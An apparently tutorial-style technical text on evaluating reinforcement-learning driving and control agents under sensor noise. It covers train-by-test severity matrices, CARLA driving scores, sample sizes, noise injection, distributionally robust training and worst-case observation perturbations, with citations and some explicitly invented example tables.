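At least one whole kind of disturbance should stay out of training. *Quantification before Selection* (2022) did this with simulated walking robots. The policies trained while seven physical properties varied, and the test added noise to their velocity readings, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 1.0.

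Constant bias is a good held-out disturbance for a driving agent trained on random noise. In *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023), a study of a robot pushing objects, noise that stayed constant through an episode reduced success more than noise redrawn at every step. The policy seemed to do slightly better with some redrawn noise than with none. The held-out disturbance should also differ in mechanism from those used in training, because a second blur filter is hardly new to an agent trained with another.

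### What earlier tests found

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both regimes under one protocol. They used six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a one-legged robot hop, and built three versions of each:

- D (deterministic) keeps physical properties such as mass and friction at their default values.
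- R (random) draws each property from an interval around its default at the start of every episode.
- E (extreme) draws each property from the two intervals on either side of that one.

For the hopping robot, friction is 0.8 in D, 0.5 to 1.1 in R, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in E. The researchers trained agents on each version and tested them on all three, giving nine training and test pairs. They trained most algorithms for 15,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000, and they repeated the whole procedure five times. They chose settings such as the learning rate by success on the training version, so the test versions did not influence the choice.

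Three scores summarise the nine pairs. Default is the success rate when training and testing both use D, and Interpolation is the rate when both use R. Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three rates: trained on D and tested on R, trained on D and tested on E, and trained on R and tested on E.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 ± 6.1% | 76.6 ± 1.5% | 63.7 ± 2.1% |
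| PPO | 78.2 ± 1.5% | 70.6 ± 6.7% | 48.4 ± 3.2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 ± 8.1% | 85.2 ± 6.6% | 59.3 ± 5.8% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 ± 6.7% | 46.3 ± 4.7% | 33.5 ± 4.6% |

A2C and PPO both train a policy with a critic and have no special mechanism for generalisation. EPOpt updates the policy only on the worst tenth of episodes, and RL² gives the policy a memory so that it can adapt. On average, neither EPOpt nor RL² beat plain A2C at extrapolation, and EPOpt combined with A2C hardly learned at all. Scores varied widely between tasks. A2C scored 100% for interpolation and 93.6% for extrapolation on the cart and pole, while PPO on the hopping robot fell from 85.5% in the default setting to 39.7% for interpolation and 10.4% for extrapolation.

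Two of the three rates in the extrapolation score come from agents that trained with no variation, so the score understates or overstates how well an agent trained on a range performs beyond it. Only the R-to-E rate measures that. The interpolation score uses test values drawn from the same interval as the training values, with no part of that interval held out from training. In E, every property lies outside its training interval at once, so the results do not show what happens when only one does. The study also changed the physics and left the observations exact, so it is a model for the test protocol but only indirect evidence about sensor errors.

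Kirk and colleagues argue that poor extrapolation is to be expected. Training adjusts a policy only on the situations that arise during training, and the standard objective does not determine the policy's output elsewhere. With standard methods, they write, there is "no reason to expect a policy to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values". Success would require something more, such as prior knowledge, an assumption about how the environments vary, or adaptation while the agent runs.

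Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) later tried one such addition in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their SAC agent estimates the context from its recent experience, using a network trained together with the policy.

| Task and context | Training values | Most extreme test values | Score inside the range | Score beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
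| Cart and pole, time between steps | 0.007 to 0.057 | 0.002 and 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Four-legged robot, torso mass | 25 to 75 | 1 and 100 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Pendulum, length | 0.07 to 1.58 | 0.01 and 10 | 1.01 | −0.03 |
| Car on a hill, engine power | −5 to 5 | −10 and 10 | 0.32 | −0.12 |

A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and a score of 1 matches a reference agent trained only on the default context. On the pendulum, the tested agent went from matching the reference agent to doing no better than chance. Scores above 1 are less impressive than they look, because the reference agent may itself do badly at extreme values. A specialist agent would have been a more informative reference. In the hill-climbing task, a version that trained the two networks separately scored 0.58 inside the range and 0.55 beyond it, so both the method and the task contributed to the collapse there.

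*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) adds the explicit assumption that transitions and rewards change linearly with the context near a training context. This lets the program generate training data for contexts it has not visited, but only nearby ones. The argument of Kirk and colleagues is therefore still a good reason not to presume success. It does not imply failure, since plain A2C extrapolated well on the cart and pole, so the only way to find out is to test.

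### The train-by-test matrix

A fuller test is to train a separate agent at each severity and test every agent at all of them, which gives a matrix of results. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) reports such a matrix for a cart and pole. The success rates below are invented for a left turn with random position noise.

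| Trained at | Tested at 0 m | Tested at 1 m | Tested at 2 m | Tested at 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 97% | 88% | 61% | 24% |
| 1 m | 95% | 93% | 80% | 43% |
| 2 m | 91% | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| 4 m | 78% | 78% | 77% | 72% |

The diagonal shows the specialist agents, each tested at the severity it was trained on. Their scores fall from 97% to 72% because noise hides information that training at that severity did not recover. A low score can mean a poor agent or a hard test, so Witty and colleagues trained reference agents on each test condition to help tell the two apart.

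Each row is one agent's severity curve. Entries to the right of the diagonal show extrapolation to harsher conditions than the agent trained for, and entries to the left show its performance in milder ones. Each column shows how different agents perform on the same test. In the 4 m column, the agent trained without noise scores 24% and the specialist 72%, so 48 points of the first agent's loss come from not having trained at that level. The first column shows how much training with noise reduces clean performance, which here is 19 points for the agent trained at the harshest level.

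Matrices of training severity against test severity are often lopsided. In *An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022), which simulates laser equipment, policies trained in the noisiest setting still did well in quieter ones, while policies trained in quieter settings lost performance in noisier ones. The rows can also be almost identical. *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that the amount of noise in training made little difference at test noise of up to σ = 0.5. Where that happens, the task itself tolerates the noise, and training with noise does not explain the result.

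A single agent may fall short of the results on the diagonal however well it trains. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that, for some families of environments, no learner can find the best policy for each one without further experience in it. In the left turn, a specialist for noisy sensors can always wait for a wide gap and a specialist for exact sensors can take a narrower one, but an agent that doesn't know the severity has to compromise. Filling the matrix also takes a lot of training, since four severities with five runs each require 20 agents. A tester who cannot train that many can train a specialist at the harshest test level alone.

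### Scores

The success rate is the easiest score to interpret. Packer and colleagues prefer it to total reward because designers choose different reward functions, and because a change in the environment can alter the reward without altering what counts as success. In the left turn, reward also rises with speed, so an agent that crashes can still earn a high total.

A success rate does not distinguish an agent that hits an oncoming car from one that waits at the junction until time runs out. The test should therefore report the collision rate and average speed alongside the success rate, since an agent that never enters the junction has no collisions but also never succeeds.

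CARLA combines progress and safety in one number. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the *driving score* of a route as R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty for infractions, equal to 1 if there are none. P has had two forms. The older form multiplies a factor for every infraction, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. *Safety2Drive* (2025) writes out the newer form as

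P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j),

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j, and c_j is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object and 0.40 for a red light.

Under CARLA's older scoring formula, an agent that hits a vehicle in every quarter of the route scores 50 × 0.6² = 18 if it stops halfway and 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13 if it finishes. Under the newer formula, it scores 20.8 for stopping halfway and 26.3 for finishing. CARLA's organisers changed the formula because the older one rewarded participants for stopping early. In a disturbance test, fog that makes a bad driver stall halfway can raise its score under the older formula. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score on long routes to avoid this effect.

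Scores from different versions are not comparable. Wang and colleagues report 65.89 and 73.86 for the same driving model under two protocols that treat slow driving differently. A tester should name the version and report R and P separately. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) separates them to find out whether a low score comes from too little progress or too many violations. The routes must also be easy enough for the undisturbed agent to score well, because a disturbance can lower an already low score by only a few points. The best score on Leaderboard 2.0 was 6.8 out of 100, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

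Two further numbers describe the shape of a severity curve. The first is the share of clean performance kept, J(π, c) / J(π, 0), where J(π, c) is the average score of policy π at severity c. This share can mislead on its own. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) tested simulated robots at seven noise levels with 50 episodes each, and the agent with the highest score at every level lost a larger percentage than two of its rivals because it started higher. The second number is the severity at which success drops below a set threshold, such as 80%. It has a physical unit, so an engineer can compare it with a sensor's data sheet.

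### Why errors on recorded drives are a poor substitute

It takes much less work to disturb recorded images and measure how far the predicted path strays from the human driver's. Wang and colleagues compared this error on clean recordings with closed-loop driving scores for seven published driving models, and found no significant relation (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). The model with the smallest error, 0.73, had the second-lowest driving score, 37.72, while the model with the highest driving score, 65.89, had an error of 0.92.

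*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons for such disagreements. A recording contains only the situations the expert reached, and the error measure counts a safe alternative path as a mistake. Other cars in the recording do not react, and the software that turns a path into steering and braking is not used. The first reason matters most with disturbances, because the drift caused by a biased heading sensor cannot build up in a recording.

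Newer measures computed on recordings predict closed-loop results better. A composite of collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score across eight models. But the model that ranked third on the composite came fifth in closed loop, where it drove cautiously and was penalised for being slow. All eight models had undisturbed sensors, so this is weak evidence that the composite would work under severe disturbance. The composite can still help discard weak candidates before the closed-loop test.

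### How many episodes and how many training runs

A test of one trained policy needs a sample of episodes, but a test of a training method also needs a sample of training runs. A trained policy has fixed weights, so the uncertainty in its results comes from the traffic and the noise, and more test episodes reduce it. Retraining with another random seed gives a different policy, and more episodes with the first policy do not show how the new one will drive.

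Suppose that a policy drives 200 test episodes without a collision. If its true collision rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149.

If an agent has no collisions in 200 episodes of one turn each, a true collision rate of about 1.5%, or one in 67 turns, is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes, provided none had a collision. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a collision, and the result applies only to the severity tested.

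Suppose five training runs of one method succeed in 95%, 94%, 93%, 95% and 53% of 200 episodes each at some high severity. The mean is 86%. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points, but the spread between runs gives 8.3 points, which is the right figure for the uncertainty of the method's average. A single further run can differ by much more, since the standard deviation between runs is 18.5 points. Such spreads occur in practice. In the study by Packer and colleagues, PPO with a recurrent network had an extrapolation score of 21.6% with a standard deviation of 10.1 points over five runs.

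Ndir and colleagues trained ten times and tested each resulting agent for 20 episodes in each context, which gives 200 scores per context. They summarise these with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. This is a stable way to compare methods, but it could leave out the failed run in the example above, so a driving test should also report the worst run.

### A worked severity curve

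The figures in this table are invented too. Agents A and B both trained on position noise of 0 to 2 m, excluding values around 1 m, and the tester ran 1,000 episodes per point. The specialists come from the diagonal of the matrix above.

| Severity | Regime | Agent A | Agent B | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | Clean | 96% | 92% | 97% |
| 1 m | Interpolation | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| 2 m | Edge of the training range | 85% | 83% | 87% |
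| 3 m | Extrapolation | 60% | 73% | not trained |
| 4 m | Extrapolation | 31% | 62% | 72% |

A has the higher success rate up to the edge, although its lead of 2 percentage points there could be due to chance (the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points). Linear interpolation between the measurements puts the crossing at about 2.1 m, and at 4 m B leads by 31 points. This could happen if A acts on the latest reading while B averages over the last second. Averaging does slightly worse when the readings are exact, because it includes older ones, but helps when they are noisy.

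A test that stopped at 2 m would have favoured A. At 4 m, A keeps 32% of its clean performance and B keeps 67%. Success drops below 80% at nearly the same severity for both, 2.2 m for A and 2.3 m for B, but it drops below 70% at 2.6 m for A and 3.3 m for B. B has the higher average over all five points, 80% to 73%, but the tester could reverse that by adding points inside the training range. The whole curve is therefore worth publishing. A is the better choice if the sensor's error never exceeds 2 m, but B is better if the error can reach 4 m.

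### Faults that void a claim

Any of the following is enough to reject a claim that an agent generalises to unseen severities:

- The researchers retrained the agent at every test severity. All the scores then lie on the diagonal of the matrix and show what specialists can do.
- They tuned on the test levels. Choosing the learning rate, or which saved copy of the policy to keep, by its score at 4 m makes 4 m part of the training process. If tuning needs a harsh level, they can reserve 3 m for it and report only higher levels as unseen.
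- They trained once and credited the method. The result may still hold for that one policy.
- They gave no clean score. A success rate of 60% at 4 m is a small loss for an agent that starts at 62% and a large one for an agent that starts at 97%.
- They left failed outputs out of the average. Liao and colleagues found that the usual error measures skip cases in which a model produces no valid path, so they add a penalty for the share of such cases. In a closed-loop test, an episode without a usable command should count as a failure.
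- They did not state the training range, so nobody can tell which test severities were new.

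## Training and testing under random sensor noise

The simplest way to prepare an agent for sensor noise is to train it on noisy readings, a method called *noise injection*. At each step, the training program adds a random error to the observation before the policy receives it, while the reward still depends on the true state of the road. Noise injection takes a few lines of code and works with DQN, PPO, SAC and almost any other method. Researchers have applied random noise to the speed and position inputs of racing agents, and have used it to test agents trained against worst-case disturbances. The results are mixed, and some of the agents that coped well with noise had never trained with it.

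### Choosing the training noise

Two noise distributions with the same standard deviation can expose an agent to quite different errors. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 1 m never produces an error larger than 1.73 m, whereas normally distributed noise has no upper limit.

The engineer can fix the noise's standard deviation σ for all of training or draw a new one for each episode. An agent trained only at σ = 2 m never receives exact readings, so it may drive too cautiously when the sensor works well. Drawing σ between 0 and 2 m exposes the agent to both accurate and noisy readings, and an agent with memory can estimate the current σ from how much successive readings jump.

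The error can change at every step or stay constant for an episode. If it changes, averaging ten readings with 2 m of noise reduces the error to about 2/√10, or 0.63 m, provided the agent corrects for movement between them. A policy without memory can't average readings, and averaging does not remove a constant error.

Noise can also increase gradually, for example by 0.5 m each time the agent's success rate passes 90%, so that the agent first learns the basic task from clear readings. Santara, Rudra and colleagues (2020) tested this principle in *MADRaS*, a driving simulator built on TORCS, by varying the track instead of the noise. A PPO agent trained only on the hardest track never completed a lap. With the same total training, agents that started on one of two easier tracks completed 27% and 46% of laps on the hardest one. This supports raising noise gradually only indirectly, since the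 readings were equally good throughout.

### Why noise can help or hurt

Suppose a policy aims k degrees back towards the lane centre for every metre that the car appears to be off it. Position noise with standard deviation σ then shakes the aim by kσ degrees, and the average squared error in the aim becomes

E = E₀ + k²σ²,

where E₀ is the error with exact readings. Without noise, training has no reason to keep k small. With noise, the second term penalises a large k, so the policy learns to react less to that reading.

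If the agent has two readings of the same distance, it can learn to favour the more accurate one. The best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of a reading's error, so readings with σ of 1 m and 3 m get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent only learns these weights if the training noise is roughly the right size for each sensor.

Training on random noise can make an agent worse at handling bias, because a policy that reacts less to a reading also corrects real errors more slowly. In the earlier example of a heading sensor with a constant 1° error, a policy with k = 5 stopped drifting at 20 cm. If noise in training lowers k to 2, the drift stops at 50 cm.

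Noise also weakens the learning signal. Suppose the left turn is safe when the nearest oncoming car is more than 30 m away. With 5 m of noise, a reading of 30 m may mean a true distance of 25 m or 35 m, so the same observation and action lead to a crash in some stored records and a success in others. The critic can only learn the average of these outcomes, and the estimated values of going and waiting move closer together. The number of episodes needed to tell two averages apart grows with (s/d)², where d is their difference and s is the spread of individual results. If noise halves d, the agent needs about four times as many episodes. With too few episodes, it may drive badly at every noise severity, including zero.

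### A matrix in which training with noise failed

This may be what happened in the disturbance-injection study by Glossop and colleagues. Their train-by-test matrix is for a cart and pole, so it is only indirect evidence about driving. It covers PPO and RAP, a method that trains against a set of learned opponents, at several levels of white noise (noise redrawn at every step). Training lasted a million steps, and each test result is an average over 25 episodes of at most 250 steps.

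Agents trained without noise generally did best, even on noisy tests. Agents trained with any observation noise scored almost zero, both at unseen severities and at the severity they had trained on. These results therefore show that training failed, but they cannot show how well a successfully trained agent would extrapolate.

Too little training may have caused the failure with noisy observations. Glossop and colleagues checked this by training PPO for up to two million steps, and the agents trained with noise still got worse. However, their noise was a random force on the pole, and the observations were exact, so the result does not rule out this explanation.

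The supplementary tests had a more encouraging result. PPO was trained with exact readings while the pole's length and mass and the cart's mass were varied. Noise was then added to both observations and actions.

| Training | Error with exact readings | Error with noisy observations and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | 0.179 ± 0.092 | 2.531 ± 5.961 |
| Small variation | 0.148 ± 0.074 | 0.501 ± 0.108 |
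| Medium variation | 0.160 ± 0.087 | 0.629 ± 0.100 |
| Large variation | 0.276 ± 0.043 | 0.347 ± 0.038 |

The noise was a new kind of disturbance for all four agents. The spread of 5.961 suggests that a few very bad results account for much of the first agent's error, so varied physics may help mainly by preventing occasional collapse. The agent with the largest variation was the least accurate with exact readings.

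White noise was also one of the easier disturbances. Four agents trained without disturbances handled it well, and an observation error lasting only two steps hardly affected them, even when very large. But a sudden, lasting offset sharply reduced their performance, and errors that rose and fell in a regular wave soon reduced the score to zero. Testing with only white noise can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

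### Racing with noisy observations and actions

Santara and colleagues trained six PPO agents to drive one car around the Corkscrew track. The agents observed their position on the track, their heading, their speed and the distances to the track edges. For some agents, the simulator added noise to these observations, to the agents' commands, or to both. Commands ranged from −1 to 1, and the command noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The researchers then tested all six agents with noisy observations and command noise of 0.5, over at least 100 episodes.

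| Noise in training | Average share of lap covered | Average speed | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 52.5 km/h | Both kinds of noise |
| Observations | 19% | 30.8 km/h | Command noise |
| Commands, 0.1 | 12% | 30.0 km/h | Observation noise, stronger command noise |
| Commands, 0.5 | 64% | 48.7 km/h | Observation noise |
| Observations, and commands at 0.1 | 63% | 48.9 km/h | Stronger command noise |
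| Observations, and commands at 0.5 | 68% | 46.9 km/h | Nothing |

The best agent covered 68% of the lap, but it was trained for this disturbance, so the result does not measure generalisation. The agent trained only with strong command noise covered almost as much, although it had not been trained on noisy observations. Strong command noise repeatedly pushes the car off its intended line, and the agent had probably learned to recover from this. Wrong sensor readings cause similar errors.

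Adding observation noise to training had inconsistent effects. It lowered performance by 19 percentage points when the commands were exact, but raised it by 51 points when command noise was 0.1 and by 4 points when command noise was 0.5. This pattern does not fit any simple account of noise injection. It could come from differences between training runs, but Santara and colleagues do not report the spread between runs. They also do not state the size of the observation noise or how the agents drove without noise. The study supports training with the combination of disturbances expected in use, but it is weak evidence for training with observation noise alone.

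*Energy-Aware Path Following* tested its policy under sensor noise beyond the range used in training, and the policy's typical distance from the path more than quadrupled. The paper has no matching policy trained on exact readings, so the test doesn't show whether training with noise made the decline in performance smaller or larger.

### A left turn with seven noise levels

In *Integrated Decision and Control*, Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested a left-turn policy in a real car at a real junction, with simulated traffic and traffic signals. The policy controls steering and acceleration, and takes the positions, speeds and headings of up to eight other cars as input. Unlike the model-free agents described so far, it learned using explicit equations for how cars move.

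The team added white noise at seven levels, from none to the values in the last column.

| Reading | Noise at level 3 | Noise at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars' positions | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Other cars' speeds | 0.15 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Other cars' headings | 4.2° | 8.4° |
| Own distance from the planned path | 0.051 m | 0.102 m |
| Own heading relative to the path | 0.051° | 0.102° |

Up to noise level 3, the car's steering, acceleration, sideways speed and rate of turn hardly changed. Above that they varied more, mainly because the steering became less steady, but Guan and colleagues still judged the car stable. They describe no noise in training, so the agent appears not to have encountered any of the six noise levels before testing.

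The result is weak evidence about collisions because the team made one run per level and reported only the car's motion and commands. A separate program, the *safety shield*, checked each command and replaced any that would lead to a collision within the next five steps, or half a second. A safe run therefore shows that the policy and shield were safe in combination, and the shield may have corrected some of the policy's mistakes.

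The position noise was also mild compared with the policy's safety margin. In training, the program represented each car by two circles of 2.5 m radius and penalised the policy whenever one car's circles overlapped another's. An error of 0.30 m is 6% of the required 5 m between circle centres. The heading noise was more serious, because a heading error of 8.4° puts a car's predicted position off by 2.9 m after 20 m of travel. However, the errors changed at every step and largely cancelled over the turn.

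### LiDAR noise and a prediction of danger

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* gives its agents an extra input that estimates how soon they will collide or leave the road. After each training episode, the program labels each observation with the number of steps until the next such failure, up to 60. A second network learns to predict this number as a probability distribution, which the policy receives along with the ordinary observation.

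The study compared five safe reinforcement-learning methods with and without this prediction. Each agent trained on 5,000 recorded scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, with four random seeds. The noise test used 500 other scenes per noise level and added noise only to the LiDAR readings. The simulator divides these readings by the LiDAR's 50 m range, so σ = 0.01 means 0.5 m and σ = 0.1 means 5 m. The paper describes no noise in training, so every noisy level appears to test the agents on a kind of disturbance they had not trained on.

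Agents with the prediction earned more reward and caused less harm at low to moderate noise. The clearest gain was with CPO, a method that limits how much harm the policy may cause while it learns. The cost score adds 2 for each collision or road departure. With plain CPO, the score rose from about 2 without noise to more than 10, even at fairly low noise levels. With the prediction, it stayed below 3 at all levels tested. Performance still declined once the noise was strong enough to obscure the signal.

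To find out why, the researchers compared the commands each policy gave for clean and noisy versions of 100 observations. The prediction reduced the variance of the commands by 3.5 percentage points at σ = 0.01 and by 79.7 points at σ = 0.1. Steadier commands are not necessarily better, because a policy that ignored its sensors would be perfectly steady. In clean conditions, CPO with the prediction was also more cautious and reached its destination in 82% of scenes, compared with 88% for plain CPO. Its higher rewards under noise suggest that it was still making progress, but confirming this would require success rates at each noise level.

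### Missing information that the agent can recognise

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning for Navigation via Structured State Abstraction* (Abdel-Aziz, Elbamby and colleagues, 2023), two agents search for a goal on a 15-by-15 grid with 25 obstacles. Each agent knows its own position, receives an 8-by-8 view of the cells around it and exchanges learned signals with the other. It has up to 1,024 steps to reach the goal.

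The agents trained without sensor noise. In testing, each free or blocked cell in the view had a set probability of appearing as "unknown". Even at 60%, performance measured over 100 episodes declined only slightly. Far more cells were hidden than in training, but the agents had already encountered the value "unknown" because obstacles had blocked parts of their view.

The structured input is a *quadtree*. The program divides the view into four squares and keeps dividing each square until all its cells have the same value or only one cell is left. A large open area can then be one entry instead of dozens. A second network learns to use the current view and the other agent's signals to remove branches that the policy does not need. With exact views, agents using this method learned faster and scored higher than agents given the full image or the full tree.

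Abdel-Aziz and colleagues credit the structure for the tolerance to hidden cells, arguing that it helps the agent recognise similar situations. But they did not test the other agents with hidden cells, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Random gaps also break up the areas that a quadtree summarises. In an open area with 60% of cells hidden, the chance that a block of four cells still has a single value is 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴, or about 16%. If the structure did help, it probably did so because the second network removed much of the resulting detail.

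The test was also easier because the goal never changed to "unknown" when it was in view and the policy had memory. If the program chose the hidden cells afresh at each step, an agent that stayed near a cell for five steps had a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. For a driving agent, the closest equivalent is a list that briefly marks a car's position as unknown instead of giving a filler value. The grid result does not show that an agent can cope with readings that are wrong but look normal.

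### Training for the worst noise pattern

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all stored experience, so a rare kind of noise has little influence. Suppose 90% of the records have mild noise and an average error of 1.0, and 10% have severe noise and an average error of 3.0. If a change to the network lowers the mild-noise error to 0.8 but raises the severe-noise error to 4.0, the overall average falls from 1.20 to 1.12, so ordinary training would accept the change.

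*Distributionally robust training* instead minimises the error of the worst group:

min over θ of max over j of L_j(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_j is the average error on group j. It would reject the change, because the worst error rises from 3.0 to 4.0.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to a simulated surface vessel that steers around fixed obstacles in swirling currents. Their method, DRIQN, extends IQN, a relative of DQN that learns the whole distribution of future reward instead of only its average. It works in four steps:

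1. Each episode has one noise pattern, and the program stores its records in the group for that pattern.
2. The program computes the error L_j for each group and its gradient, ∇L_j, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest.
3. It solves a small optimisation problem to find a weight λ_j for each group. The weights add up to 1 and depend on both the errors and the gradients.
4. It changes the last layer of the network in the direction −Σ λ_j ∇L_j.

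The weighted sum lets the program learn from all the groups instead of only the worst. Applying the change to the whole network rather than just the last layer cut the success rate at the highest noise level from 42% to 22%.

The main experiment used Gaussian and Poisson noise at three intensities. Both methods in this table always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

| Noise intensity | Success, IQN | Success, DRIQN | Collisions, IQN | Collisions, DRIQN |
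|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 63% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 55% | 45% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 42% | 57% | 55% |

Zhang and colleagues report 13.51% more successes and 12.28% fewer collisions than the runner-up at the highest noise intensity. No single version of DRIQN achieved both gains. The first figure is the relative increase in success rate from 37% to 42%, a difference of five percentage points. The second comes from a more cautious version, which had a collision rate of 50% but succeeded in only 30% of episodes.

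Each evaluation used 15 environments for each of nine training seeds, or 135 episodes in total. If the final scores come from one such evaluation and the episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference in success is about six points, so the five-point gain could be due to chance. But DRIQN had the same small advantage at all three noise intensities, which makes a real effect more plausible. It also led by 58% to 54% with two further types of noise.

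The study reports no separate test on unseen noise, so these scores measure how well the method handles the noise it trained with. The formula also gives no guarantee for stronger or different disturbances, because its maximum covers only the groups in the stored experience.

Focusing on bad outcomes does not always help. Glossop and colleagues also tested WCPG, which can train on the worst fraction α of the outcomes it expects, or on the plain average when α = 1. Under observation and action noise that the agents had not seen in training, WCPG's error was 0.649 at α = 0.1 and 0.319 at α = 1, compared with 2.135 for PPO. WCPG's advantage over PPO therefore did not come from focusing on the worst outcomes, and may have come from SAC, the algorithm the team built it on.

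### The cost when sensors work well

Training with disturbances can lower performance in ordinary driving. In a 2026 study, DriveZero, a driving system that learns by self-play, scored 93.11 on average when trained without perturbations and augmentation and 92.40 when trained with them, a drop of 0.71 points. The tests were not built around sensor noise and included no unseen noise severities, so they do not show whether the extra training helps when a sensor fails. The comparison also removed perturbations and augmentation together, so it does not show which of them lowered the score.

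Whether the training is worthwhile despite a lower score in undisturbed conditions depends on how often disturbances occur. If it raised the score by 10 points in disturbed conditions, it would improve the overall average once those conditions made up more than about 6.6% of driving. A tester who counts crashes instead of average scores may accept the lower score even when disturbances are much rarer, since a single bad reading at a junction can matter more than slightly slower driving everywhere else.

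## Training and testing under worst-case disturbances

Random noise rarely produces the exact error that causes a crash. In a worst-case test, the tester sets a bound on the error, and a program searches within that bound for the errors that do the most harm to a given policy. The same search can run during training so that the agent learns from the hardest cases.

A policy that performs well under random disturbances can still fail under worst-case ones. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to walk. Its average reward was 5,271 with exact readings and 5,648 with random errors of up to 0.075 in each normalised reading. It fell to 884 with the most harmful errors the researchers could find within the same bound.

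### A decision process with an adversary

Zhang and colleagues call this setting a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It extends the usual five-part definition with a set B(s) for each true state s, which contains every observation that the disturbance may produce in that state. For a perturbation bound ε, B(s) contains every observation ŝ that differs from s by at most ε in each component. An *adversary* ν picks one member of the set, ν(s). The policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the next state and the reward still depend on the true s.

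For a fixed policy, the expected return Ṽ(s) under the most harmful adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)].

The last term accounts for the later consequences of each error, so an error that brings no immediate penalty but leaves the car in a bad position three seconds later counts as harmful.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that always picks the same action in a given state can do as well as any other, but under worst-case disturbances it may not. If the bound is wide enough for a safe gap to look unsafe and an unsafe gap to look safe, a policy that goes whenever the gap looks safe can be wrong every time, whereas one that chooses at random is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example of this kind to prove that sometimes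 no policy is best in every state, because doing better in one state means doing worse in another.

### From lost reward to a smoothness penalty

The 2020 paper also proves a limit on how much return the worst disturbance can cost:

max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ in B(s)} D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

Here V(s) is the expected return without disturbance and R_max is the largest absolute reward in one step. D_TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Since α does not depend on the policy, training can lower the limit only by making the actions for s and ŝ more alike.

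The limit is useful for showing what training should penalise, but it is a very weak guarantee. In the left turn, γ is 0.99 and R_max is 1, so α is about 19,800. The discounted reward over thirty steps is at most 26, so the limit rules nothing out unless D_TV is below roughly 0.0013.

The penalty follows in three steps. First, D_TV is hard to compute for most distributions, so the derivation replaces it with a quantity that is never smaller, √(D_KL/2), where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Second, PPO usually draws a continuous action from a normal distribution. If its mean is μ(s) and its standard deviation σ is the same in every state, then for a single action such as acceleration

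D_KL = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / (2σ²).

With σ = 1 m/s², a disturbance that shifts the mean acceleration by 0.5 m/s² gives D_KL = 0.125. The distance is then at most 0.25, and its exact value is 0.20. Third, no program can check every possible state, so it adds up the states it visits in training:

P = ½ Σ_s max_{ŝ in B(s)} (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ².

Training maximises the usual objective minus κP, where P is a *smoothness penalty* and κ sets its strength. For a policy that outputs one exact action, the penalty is the distance between the actions it chooses with and without the disturbance. For DQN, the penalty applies when a disturbance changes which action scores highest, or comes close to doing so.

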